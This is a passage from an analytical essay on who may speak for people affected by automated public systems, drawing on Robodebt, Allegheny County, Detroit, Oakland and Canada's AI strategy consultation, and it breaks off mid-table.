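Táíwò called the basic claims of standpoint theory "entirely unobjectionable" in the summary of a talk for CEPPA (2020), a philosophy centre at the University of St Andrews. He objects to deference, the habit of handing authority to whoever in the room belongs to the disadvantaged group. The disadvantages that define such groups also keep most of their members out of the room. According to Holy Cross' *Elite Capture and Epistemic Deference* (2022), the notice for another talk, the "most affected" are disproportionately likely to be in prison, short of work, or among the 44% of the world's population without internet access. Those who do get in are therefore often better placed than the rest of their group, and deferring to them may do nothing for the others.

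Táíwò also thinks that deference caricatures marginalised people and weakens relationships among people working for the same ends (Jacobin, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, 2022). Deference can replace more useful work. For example, a council might give a confident former claimant the last word, feel that it had listened, and never pay anyone to trace the withdrawn claims. Táíwò prefers to judge a practice by what it changes outside the room, which he calls a constructive approach.

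He concedes, in a line quoted by The Philosopher, that deference responds to "real, morally weighty experiences" of being ignored or silenced. A council that stopped deferring to claimants might go back to ignoring them. His argument describes a tendency, so it doesn't show that any particular speaker is out of touch. For example, the claimant who had lost her home and waited seven weeks for her money still got into the benefits hearing.

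### What makes a spokesperson legitimate

Organisations with members have a good reply to the charge of elite capture. A claimants' union can choose, instruct and dismiss its spokesperson. He may be better educated than the members he represents, as the leading AIDS activists were, but he is still accountable to them. A representative whom officials pick because she belongs to the relevant group has no such accountability to its members.

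Even when a claimants' group has members, those who can't attend meetings have little control over its leaders, and claimants who never joined have none. In *Abnormal Justice*, Fraser says that even the best civil society bodies are not representative or democratic enough to settle who counts, and that they can't make binding decisions. She wants formal institutions with fair procedures and elected representatives to work alongside them. She was writing about global disputes, but the same arrangement could apply in a city, where a claimants' group would press its case and the elected council would decide. However, claimants are a minority of voters, so the council can always refuse them without much electoral risk.

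At a minimum, a legitimate spokesperson needs to meet three conditions:

- **Selection.** The people he speaks for chose him, in a way that all of them had a real chance to join. The city and the vendor did not choose him for them.
- **Reporting back.** He tells them what happened, in words they can follow, and gets their answer before he agrees to anything important.
- **Removal.** They can replace him without the city's permission and without any risk to their benefits.

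The organiser at the benefits hearing has met about sixty of the 1,210 flagged claimants, roughly 5%. The council should ask who chose him, when he last reported to them and how they could replace him. If he has no good answers, he can still give evidence. How he got his position has no bearing on whether honest people are withdrawing their claims, and an elected organiser could be wrong about that. He needs a mandate only when he makes commitments on other people's behalf, for example by accepting a stricter threshold in return for removing the address field.

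Rules on participation can blur the difference between describing one's own experience and representing others. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, cite draft California regulations from November 2024, which suggested that businesses assessing privacy risks could involve some of the consumers whose data they process, or organisations that represent consumers. A few consumers can describe their own experience but can't make commitments for anyone else. An organisation may have a mandate, or it may only provide services to people who never chose it to represent them.

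### A people with its own institutions

Long before anyone asked them about data, some affected communities had decided who belongs and who may speak for them. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. In *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, a literature review from the Alan Turing Institute, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) say that early work on data justice was mostly Anglo-European and left Indigenous and other non-Western values underrepresented. They want affected peoples to take part as rights-holders who help set the standards.

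The best-known statement of Indigenous data sovereignty is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They complement an earlier set called FAIR, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Making data easy to reuse also makes it easy to use them against a people's wishes. Authority to control means that the people's own governing bodies decide, which is much more than a right to comment.

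The political theorist Anna Stilz, a critic of the all-affected principle, offers one argument for this. Fung and Gray report her point that a minority such as the Navajo may have full voting rights in the United States and still lack the votes to protect its interests. She adds that self-government suffers when outsiders gain influence over a group's decisions merely because those decisions affect them. A software company is affected if a people refuses to share its recordings, but that is a weak reason to give the company a say.

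Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how such authority can work. It serves the local iwi, or tribes, and has decades of recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it asked speakers to read sentences aloud and collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It used this data to build speech recognition for the language. Te Hiku turned down outside companies that wanted the data, and it shares its work under a licence that is based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, and requires uses to benefit Māori.

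Speakers had reason to trust Te Hiku because it already belonged to their community, and it could refuse companies because it held the recordings. But its control is limited, because a developer that gathers speech from the open internet can train a model on other Māori recordings without asking any iwi.

### Why the model does not carry over to benefit claimants

Benefit claimants have no comparable institutions. They don't share a language or a line of descent, and most have never met. People start claiming when they lose a job or fall ill, and many stop within months. Some would hate their neighbours to know. Nobody has the authority to grant or refuse a licence on behalf of them all.

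Claimants also can't withhold their data. Te Hiku could refuse a company and carry on broadcasting, but a claimant who leaves the address field blank may not get paid. The professional writers in another of Suresh and colleagues' invented cases are better placed, because they have a trade union to organise them and newsrooms have copyrights to bargain with.

Claimants could build their own institution. In Fung and Gray's collection, the political theorist Melissa Williams argues that people who share a vulnerability, such as exposure to climate change, can together create bodies that can make binding decisions. This would take claimants years and steady funding, and the council votes on the fraud score much sooner.

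Unlike the organiser, the city has a list of everyone the system has flagged. It could post each of them a ballot paper through an independent body that kept their names from both the council and the organiser. The people on the list could elect two or three paid representatives for a year, with a recall vote if enough of them asked for one. Turnout might be low, especially among people who have just lost their homes and no longer get their post. To reach them, the city could choose some extra representatives by lot and send someone to find them.

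## Why testimony weighs less than papers and policy reports

Claimants may elect a representative to sit with the council, but she may still lose most arguments to a consultant's report. This is partly reasonable, because a good study can establish things that one person's account can't. But councillors may also discount testimony for bad reasons, such as prejudice against the speaker or a rule of evidence that doesn't suit the question.

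### Disbelief and missing words

The philosopher Miranda Fricker described two wrongs of this kind in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). One of them, testimonial injustice, happens when a hearer believes a speaker less than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in Alabama convicts a Black man of rape although the evidence plainly supports his account.

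Under this definition, giving a speaker too little credence is a testimonial injustice only if prejudice is the cause. If nine in ten accounts like the flagged claimant's turn out to be accurate when checked, a councillor who thinks hers is as likely to be false as true is giving it too little credence. He commits a testimonial injustice if he doubts her because he assumes that people on benefits lie, but if an official's wrong figures misled him, he has made an innocent mistake.

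Doubt can also be correct. If the claimant said that the system flags everyone who moves house, the council should doubt that claim, because she knows about only one flag. Councillors can test themselves by asking whether they would be as doubtful if the engineer generalised from one case. Even if they are right to doubt the claimant's generalisation, they may be wrong to doubt that she lost her flat.

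Hermeneutical injustice happens when people can't understand or explain an important part of their own experience because the shared language has no concept for it. The concept is missing because people like them had little part in shaping that language. Fricker describes the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, the best explanation she could find for leaving was "personal reasons", and her claim failed. The women who met to discuss her case and their own settled on the name "sexual harassment", one of the terms Fraser credits to separate feminist forums.

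Fricker doesn't count every missing concept as an injustice. Someone with an illness that no doctor yet understands is unlucky. Withholding information is a different problem from lacking a concept. The claimant didn't know at first that her addresses had triggered the flag, but the city could have told her in words everyone already knew.

Fricker's idea comes closer to describing honest people who abandon a valid claim because they are frightened or worn out. They may only be able to say "I just gave up". A listener can't tell immediately whether someone this vague has no valid claim or can't find the words to explain it. The listener can find out by asking what happened, in order, and checking the parts that left a record.

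### The claimant's account in an evidence review

Suppose the council postpones its vote and asks a research officer to review the evidence on automated fraud scores. The claimant's account of her three addresses is in the minutes of the hearing. The officer has no prejudice against her and follows ordinary practice.

| Stage | What happens to her account | Good reason | Where the reason stops applying |
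|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The officer searches indexed journals and government websites, which don't include the minutes | A search needs limits that somebody else can repeat | The system is six months old, so the minutes are one of the few sources about it |
| Grading | The organiser submits her account anyway, and the officer ranks it below every trial and survey | One case cannot show how often an error occurs | One confirmed case can prove that the error is possible |
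| Citation | The officer cites the vendor's trial by author and date, and calls the claimant "a stakeholder" | Her name could expose her to retaliation | A reference number would let readers find the account without identifying her |
| Summary | Councillors get two pages that mention "some delays" and omit the addresses | Councillors have little time to read | The addresses are the part they could do something about |
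| Recommendation | The officer advises the council to buy the system and monitor it | One case is a poor reason to reject a whole system | The monitoring will use city records that count honest people who gave up as frauds prevented |

Small losses at each stage add up. If each of the five stages kept four in five accounts like hers, only about a third would affect the recommendation (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Someone who reviewed only one stage might well conclude that the officer had treated testimony fairly.

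The grading stage does the most damage because it looks the most scientific. Reviewers in medicine usually rank randomised trials above studies that only observe patients, and put single cases near the bottom. This order makes sense for finding out whether a treatment works better on average, and for estimating rates. From the claimant's case alone, the council can infer only that at least one of the 970 honest people flagged had the problem.

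But the council also needs to know whether the system can flag someone because she lost her home. If the engineer says it can't, one confirmed case is enough to prove the engineer wrong. For this purpose, the officer should grade the account by how well it has been confirmed, not by the size of the sample.

Testimony about causes must be confirmed, as the campaign against the MMR vaccine showed. Nobody could observe how the same child would have developed without the injection, but the city can recalculate a fraud score. If it enters the same claim with one address instead of three and the score falls below the threshold, the addresses triggered the flag. The test would take a few minutes and would also show if the investigator had guessed the trigger wrongly.

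The council could then estimate the rate from a random sample. If an auditor drew 100 flagged claims at random and found that 20 came from people who had recently lost a home, the true share among all flagged claims would probably be between 12% and 28%. The claimant's account can't supply this figure, but without that account the auditor might not have known to check whether claimants had lost a home.

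### What it costs to testify

Consultants are paid for the time they spend writing a report, but witnesses usually give their time for free. In Chicago, at least 200 volunteers read police complaints at weekly meetings over five months. If all of them attended every meeting, and each meeting lasted two hours, they gave more than 8,000 hours in total, or over four years of full-time work for one person.

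Organisations face the same problem. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Inviting Civil Society Into the AI Conversation*, the director of a Québec research centre on inequality complains that researchers very often ask community groups for in-kind contributions before letting them join a project. The letter doesn't estimate the cost, but it cites an Imagine Canada survey in which 61% of responding charities said they didn't understand how AI might apply to their sector. Many groups would therefore have to pay for training before they could comment on a technical document.

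Short deadlines make it harder for testimony to carry weight. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Australia's Digital Transformation Agency got four days instead of four weeks to review an online system for recovering benefit debts. The agency told officials not to present its work as an endorsement. A volunteer group with the same four days would probably have produced less and would have had less power to stop anyone from using its name.

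Testifying also imposes burdens that seldom appear in a budget. A claimant who speaks through an interpreter loses about half of her five minutes if the interpreter repeats each sentence after her. If the vendor will explain the score only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement, the organiser may learn how it works but be unable to explain it to the claimants who sent him. The claimant may have to describe the loss of her home to an investigator, the organiser, the council and then a researcher. She also knows that the office she is criticising will handle her next claim.

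The credit for testimony often goes to somebody else. If an academic interviews the claimant and publishes an article, she may appear in it as "Participant 14". Many medical journals follow rules under which supplying information isn't enough to make a person an author. An author must also help to write or revise the article, approve it and answer for it. These rules give readers someone to hold responsible. But the academic can list the article when he applies for a job, and the next council may invite him as an expert on losing a home, while the claimant still has to speak under "public comment".

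### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case in which officials discounted early warnings. The scheme was an automated system for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits, later investigated by Commissioner Catherine Holmes in a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The system compared the earnings recipients had declared with the earnings employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. If a recipient didn't explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as her real fortnightly income.

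In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the other half. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the system averages this over all 26 fortnights, which assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 13 when she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar over A$100, she appears to owe A$450 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme's 10% penalty brings this to A$6,435.

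One such case proves that averaging can produce a false debt, and officials had many. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, found in 2014 that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, advised that averaging might not comply with it.

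The warnings continued for five years. The table combines the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the commission's findings with Macdonald's list of warnings and other accounts of the report.

| When | Who gave the warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 to January 2015 | Lawyers and policy staff at Social Services | Human Services removed the mention of averaging from the proposal and kept averaging in the scheme |
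| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Left staff concerns out of briefings to the minister |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community services | The minister dealt with some practical problems and left averaging alone |
| January 2017 | An anonymous benefits worker, through a journalist | The minister dictated a reply that ignored the wrong debts |
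| March 2017 | A tribunal member, who ruled that averaging was not enough to prove a debt | Human Services did not appeal and continued averaging |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a barrister, in a conference paper | Human Services circulated a summary internally and sought no outside legal advice |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz, in draft advice | Social Services never had the draft finalised |
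| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | The government stopped relying on averaging alone two months later |

Taylor objected in writing that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She had seen the files, so she knew this from her work, and her claim needed no theory of marginal positions to support it. The Canberra Times reported that she retired in mid-2017 after her warnings had gone unheeded. The anonymous worker fared no better. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the commission's finding that the minister dictated his comments less than 15 minutes after learning of the allegations. His department later added a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some staff concerns were valid.

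ACOSS pointed out that averaging produced wrong figures, that people couldn't easily get old pay records, and that the department charged a penalty without confirming that it had reached the person. ACOSS was still objecting to averaging in *Centrelink’s compliance program* (2019), although it said it had no objection to recovering real overpayments.

Officials preferred three other kinds of evidence. One was an internal legal opinion from 2017, which held that the department could average income "as a last resort". According to the report's overview, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces, the opinion cited no law or court decision for this. Another was the department's statistic that about 80% of its first batches of letters had led to a debt. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 76% of the people in the online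 system, so the statistic counted disputed debts as successes and could not show that the debts were correct. The city's count of prevented frauds has the same flaw.

The third was a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. Macdonald reports that one of the Ombudsman's staff proposed the investigation because of what outside groups and the media were saying, so testimony had some effect. But the commission found that officials in both departments had misled the investigators. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the debts the system raised were accurate, given the information available. Ministers and officials then cited his report against ACOSS, academics and a Senate committee. Because the report came from an independent office, it outweighed hundreds of complaints, though it rested partly on what the departments had told him.

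### Whether Robodebt was testimonial injustice

Parts of Robodebt fit Fricker's definition well. The scheme treated the tax figures as the main evidence of income even when neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed them. Recipients had to prove that their own declarations were true, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for only six months. Ministers talked as if cheating were common, but Holmes wrote in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), that the evidence showed very little welfare fraud.

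Complaining could also be dangerous. In 2017 the government singled out recipients who had criticised the scheme in the media, and other recipients could see what might happen if they spoke up. The commission called the minister's use of the critics' information an abuse of power, made worse because many of them depended on his department for their living.

But prejudice against claimants can't explain everything, because officials also ignored unwelcome conclusions from their own lawyers, a tribunal, a barrister and a law firm. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme, so officials would probably have ignored claimants with doctorates too.

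The case also shows the limits of consultation as a source of knowledge. The commission found that nobody consulted external welfare groups when designing the scheme. Any recipient with irregular work could have explained the problem with averaging, but the people developing the scheme already had evidence of it. Consultation might still have helped by telling outsiders about averaging before the Cabinet voted on a proposal that didn't mention it.

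Publication helped, though slowly. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published an article in April 2018 criticising the legal basis of the debts. A tribunal member relied on the article in a ruling, and the two together prompted Social Services to ask Clayton Utz for advice. Earlier rulings had made similar points, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so Human Services could ignore them more easily.

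Two individual cases ended income averaging. In 2019 Ms Masterton and Deanna Amato each asked the Federal Court to review a debt. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt to nil, hoping to end her case without a ruling. In Amato's case, the government settled and the court declared that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. An evidence review would probably have ranked both women's accounts near the bottom. But a court has to decide whether a particular debt is lawful, so evidence about that one debt is enough.

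The government announced in 2020 it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Money could not repair all the harm, as the commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme. The commission was confident there had been other such deaths.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people whom the royal commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, and the other the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

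### Remedies for unequal credibility

Paying community researchers is the simplest remedy for unpaid work. Claimants could earn a wage for interviewing other claimants and sorting the cases. In an overview of participatory AI, Bondre counts fair pay among the key factors in good participation, and warns that projects tend to attract educated people who are easy to reach. Wages might widen that group, but they don't change how a reviewer grades the results. If the city pays, it could stop paying when it dislikes what the researchers find, so an independent body should hold the money.

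Co-authorship gives a claimant credit and lets readers cite her. She can meet the usual rules for authorship if she helps to frame the questions and revise the text, but her name becomes public. A claimants' group could sign collectively, which would protect its members but make it harder for readers to question the person who knows the most. Adding a claimant's name to an article she had no chance to change would be worse than acknowledging her actual contribution in a note.

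Councils could also admit reports that communities write themselves. *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how Measure, an organisation that Styles founded, held five meetings with about 409 residents in Austin, Texas, and turned what they said into public briefs on AI governance. Styles and colleagues report that the briefs directly informed recommendations on city policy, and conclude that evidence from communities can have authority as governance data. They don't identify a recommendation that would have been different without the residents, and Styles has an obvious interest in the programme's success. Their essay is good evidence that a community can produce such briefs, but weaker evidence that officials gave them much weight.

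A council that admits community reports must expect some bad ones. It can reasonably ask how the writers found their cases, how many people they approached, and what they did with cases that didn't fit. It should ask the vendor the same questions about its trial.

Independent technical advisers help witnesses test claims they can't test alone. An adviser working for the claimants would know to ask the city to rerun the score with one address, and could read the vendor's documents in time for the hearing. But even a good adviser could do little without access to the rules and algorithms of automated decisions, which the royal commission recommended that the government make available for independent expert scrutiny.

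People disagree about whether an adviser is enough. In *Connected Conversation*, Hamilton reports a 2023 discussion in which some participants thought people needed to understand data to take part properly. Others called this an excuse for not engaging with them, and pointed to the printed pictures that researchers had used to explain phone records in Togo. The reply was that people who don't understand the data can't challenge the questions and have to trust whoever asks them. An adviser can explain what the questions leave out, but the claimants then have to trust the adviser, so they should at least be able to choose and dismiss that person.

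Pooled case files seem the most promising remedy for the problem in the evidence review. Sixty files with the same pattern would be much harder to describe as "some delays". Each claimant would give her account once, instead of retelling it for each new inquiry, attach her letters, and decide who may see them. The file would have a reference number, so researchers and councillors could cite it without naming her.

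Robodebt offers some support for this remedy. The royal commission recommended that the new tribunal publish its important first-level decisions on benefits. It also recommended consulting advocacy bodies before changing the benefits system, and consulting frontline staff like Taylor. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations in full or in principle. Officials can still ignore the people they consult, as they ignored ACOSS, but published rulings would at least let later claimants' lawyers draw on earlier wins.

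A pooled file still can't show how often an error occurs, so the council would also need an audit. It could require the city to audit a random sample within a month once ten confirmed files show the same error. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would prevent officials from waiting indefinitely for better evidence while holding the only records that could supply it.

### Turning testimony into research

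Most of these remedies make testimony look more like research, which probably gets it more attention. A reviewer can grade "20 of 100 flagged claims involved a recent loss of housing" but can't grade a story about sleeping at a sister's flat in the same way. Comparing cases also improves the organiser's claim, since he may find that some of his sixty people had misunderstood their letters.

But a study that turns the claimant's story into a variable called "housing instability" might leave out why people moved, just as the address field did. The vendor could use the variable to improve its predictions, and the system might then become more efficient at flagging people for losing their homes.

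Styles and colleagues are testing one way to prevent such losses. Thirteen community-led organisations are working through a twelve-step research process in which an AI system drafts a research document from a team's discussion and outside data. The team checks the draft for stereotypes, cultural misreadings, invented facts and anything the system has erased, and the system then revises it. This lets people correct someone else's interpretation of their words. The results are not yet complete, and a team may find it harder to notice what is missing from a fluent draft than to write down what matters before seeing one.

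A simpler safeguard is to keep the original accounts attached to the finding. The audit would report 20 cases in 100, and readers could open the files for those cases. The claimants would see the text before publication and could add a note where they disagreed. This would take some time, and a few councillors might read only the number, but the next researcher could return to the accounts and ask a question the first one had missed.

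Even careful research may not persuade people who dislike the result. Participants in the discussion Hamilton reports said that policymakers sometimes outsource public engagement without understanding the methods, then discredit results that don't match expectations. Claimants could spend a year learning to write like researchers, only for the council to object to their sample instead of how they present their evidence.

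They would also have spent that year defending only one reason for hearing them, which is what they know. The claimant may tell the council that her seven weeks without money taught her something about the address field. She may also say that nobody should have to wait seven weeks because a computer flagged them as suspicious. Sample size doesn't affect the strength of that second statement, because it is a demand about how the city should treat people. The research officer should leave it out of the evidence grades and put it to the councillors separately, so that they have to answer it.

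## How official records filter what people say

Councillors who missed the benefits hearing must rely on the minutes. Suppose the city's public comment form has boxes for the topic, concern and follow-up. After the claimant speaks, the clerk enters "processing times", "delays for some claimants" and "staff to monitor". These entries are accurate, but a councillor reading them won't learn that the claimant objected to the flagging itself.

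Pandey and Saxena use the term "legibility trap" for this kind of filtering, in which an institution records only the input that fits its own categories. They take the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify people's lives into standard forms that officials can count and administer. In their account, the trap occurs when an agency has to answer only for what it has written down, sets its categories before anyone speaks, and has no category for the objections that would restrict it most, such as a demand not to use a system at all. Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen, and a better-run workshop wouldn't prevent it because the categories are already set.

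### Five questions about one passage

Pandey and Saxena looked for the trap in 22 documents about three American cases: a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, facial recognition in Detroit, and police surveillance equipment in Oakland, California. The documents include contracts, ordinances, evaluations, news coverage and a few texts by campaigners. They coded each document under five categories. The table shows how they applied the categories to a passage from Allegheny County's FAQ, in which the county calls community engagement "a priority for the County throughout the project" and mentions six meetings.

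| Category | What the coders looked for | What they found in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether residents appear in quotation, in paraphrase, as a number or not at all | Only the county speaks |
| Input language | The words for what residents contributed, such as "feedback" or "refusal" | "Priority" and a count of meetings |
| Decision language | The reasons officials give for what they decided | None here. Elsewhere in the document, the reasons concern accuracy |
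| Structural position | Whether residents' views come first, or in an appendix, or as a condition of acting | A prominent place, with nothing in it but procedure |
| Absence markers | Things residents said elsewhere that the document omits | Whatever people said at the meetings |

Pandey developed the codes from the first ten documents and applied them to the other twelve. Saxena coded all 22 separately, and the two settled their differences by discussion. They didn't report how often they had agreed, and argue that interpretive work doesn't need such a figure. Many scholars in the humanities would accept that, but coders who didn't expect to find the trap might not have found it. The last category is the riskiest because it depends on knowing what people said elsewhere, and many of the disagreements involved it.

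### Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County began scoring families for the risk of child maltreatment whenever someone reported them to its hotline. The county's evaluation lists the outsiders it consulted, including service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document showing that the families whose records feed the score took part. This is proxy participation, which is easy to miss because the county calls the professionals "community".

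At the community meetings, presenters discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and explained that it used only data the county already owned. An ethical review found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument. The county's 2024 evaluation examined accuracy and racial disparities. Pandey and Saxena cite a study in which the score alone produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took a report further, and staff who used their own judgement reduced it to 9%. But families also objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children, and Pandey and Saxena found that objection in none of the official documents.

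The omission is probably real, but they have less evidence for it than their stated method would provide. They say they included one community-produced document for each case, but all eight of the Allegheny documents are official. They learned of the families' objection from a 2019 study outside the 22. One author of that study was also the first-named author of the county's 2017 report on developing the tool, so at least one person close to the project had heard the objection by 2019. Five years later, the county still didn't discuss it in its evaluation.

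### Detroit

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or a council vote. They used it with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses that police can watch live. When the council was deciding whether to extend the contract in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told it that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it. The council approved the extension, and Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice.

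Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a claim about racial injustice as one preference among others, which it could outweigh with a preference for safety. They draw on the philosopher Kelly Oliver's distinction between testimony and witnessing. As they apply it, a hearing can receive testimony, such as a stated preference or concern, but not witnessing, which is an account of a structural wrong that no change to the software would fix.

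They are right that Tate's quoted answer doesn't meet Petty's point. But they took the exchange from a radio station's news story, and their 22 documents include no minutes or transcript of the hearing. A news story can't establish that nobody on the council engaged with her. The main demand didn't disappear, either. Campaigners wanted the city to stop using the software, the council voted on whether to keep paying for it, and the campaigners lost. If losing a vote counts as being filtered out, the trap applies to every defeated argument, including the bad ones.

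In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. It makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define. Petty predicted that they would use the exception repeatedly. Pandey and Saxena treat the exception as an example of the trap in legislation, but emergency exceptions also have ordinary uses. Pandey and Saxena don't count how often the police relied on this one, so they don't show whether it defeated the ordinance.

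A lawsuit later secured a binding limit on how Detroit police use the software, which testimony had not done. In June 2024 the city settled with Robert Williams, a Black man whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020 after the software matched his photograph to a shoplifter's. Under the settlement, police may not arrest anyone based on a match alone, and they must audit past cases. As in Robodebt, the limit followed from one documented error before a court. The police kept the software, though, so the campaigners still didn't get the ban they had asked for.

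### Oakland

Oakland set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents had organised against a surveillance centre at the port. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the council may approve new equipment only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena compare this requirement with the Allegheny passage, in which the county reports consultation it has already done.

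They think Oakland partly escaped the trap because of four features: a power to refuse that the city wrote into law before any particular dispute, a review body outside the police, a burden of proof on the agency that wants the equipment, and yearly reports. They call the power to refuse "a binding no", but the wording they quote lets the council consider the commission's advice and then reject it. Because the power belongs to elected councillors, the commission itself is nearer to placation than to partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

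The commission also struggled to enforce its rights. Its nine volunteer members had no full-time staff to get information out of city departments. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice sued, arguing that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by failing to hand over documents the commission had requested. If so, the city was now filtering what commissioners could read rather than what residents said.

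### What would count against the legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena say that a well-designed participatory project would refute their account if it gave a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such project in the research they reviewed. The test is fair, but their account would rarely fail it, because an agency can usually take back control that has no legal basis, and a defender of the account could then say the control was never real.

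The three cases were chosen for their differences, so they show several ways filtering can happen but not how often it does. All three are American, and all had organised opponents. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the Participation Council's advice to abandon Smart Check reached officials clearly enough, but they went ahead with the pilot anyway, so better minutes would not have changed the outcome.

### Canada's consultation

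In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, asked the public 26 questions about a national AI strategy and received more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 people in a month. Detroit's councillors could at least listen to the people who came to the hearing, whereas ISED used four AI models to read the answers and identify common themes, according to its report, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Staff checked the work at several stages. ISED drafted the report partly from the models' output, some of it word for word, and included a short summary for each of eight topics.

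In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared two of these summaries, each six sentences long, with what people had written. One was on education and skills, the other on safe AI and public trust. Mahajan first removed French, duplicate, off-topic and very short responses, which left 2,496 on education and 2,757 on trust. These 5,253 responses came from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom had answered on both topics.

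Mahajan compared the responses with the summary using an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning at right angles. A response's coverage score is its highest cosine similarity with any sentence of the summary.

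Mahajan's main model produces 3,072 numbers per text, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a summary has two sentences, with the lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and response A has the list (0.6, 0.8). The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, so the cosine similarity of two lists is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. The similarity between response A and the second sentence is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

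| Response | List | Similarity to sentence 1 | Similarity to sentence 2 | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The mean score is 0.52 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.40. Mahajan counts a response as excluded if it scores more than one standard deviation below the mean. The cut-off here is 0.12, so C is excluded.

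In the real data, the official summaries had a mean coverage of 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. Mahajan then drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. The random draws had higher mean coverage, at 0.565 for education and 0.579 for trust. The method classed 16.9% of the education responses and 15.3% of the trust responses as excluded. In the most critical group on each topic, those shares were 78.6% and 88.1%.

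### Which of the audit's numbers are informative

We can learn almost nothing from the overall exclusion rates, because about 16% of scores in any roughly bell-shaped set fall more than one standard deviation below the mean. If ISED had written a much better summary and every response had scored 0.2 higher, the cut-off would also have risen by 0.2, and the same people would have counted as excluded.

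The comparison with random responses is more informative, but it favours the random responses. They answer the same questions as the other responses, often in similar everyday language, and one response can cover several points, whereas each summary sentence is a line or two of official prose. Two members of the public who disagree may well sound more like each other than like a government department. Mahajan's methods include a version of the summary in a standardised style, which would help to separate wording from content, but the main results don't include its score.

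The statistics are also a little odd. Both official summaries scored about 2.1 standard deviations below the average random draw. If the draws followed a bell curve, nearly 2% of them would score at least that low, but Mahajan reports a probability below 0.1%. Both figures can be correct only if the draws didn't follow a bell curve.

The differences between groups of respondents are the strongest part of the audit, because the share of low scores was fixed but they could have fallen in any group. A program sorted the responses into nine groups on education and seven on trust. An AI model then read the ten responses nearest each group's centre and named the group. The table lists some of the groups.

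| Topic | Name of the group | Responses | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of Educational Technology Implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in Society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
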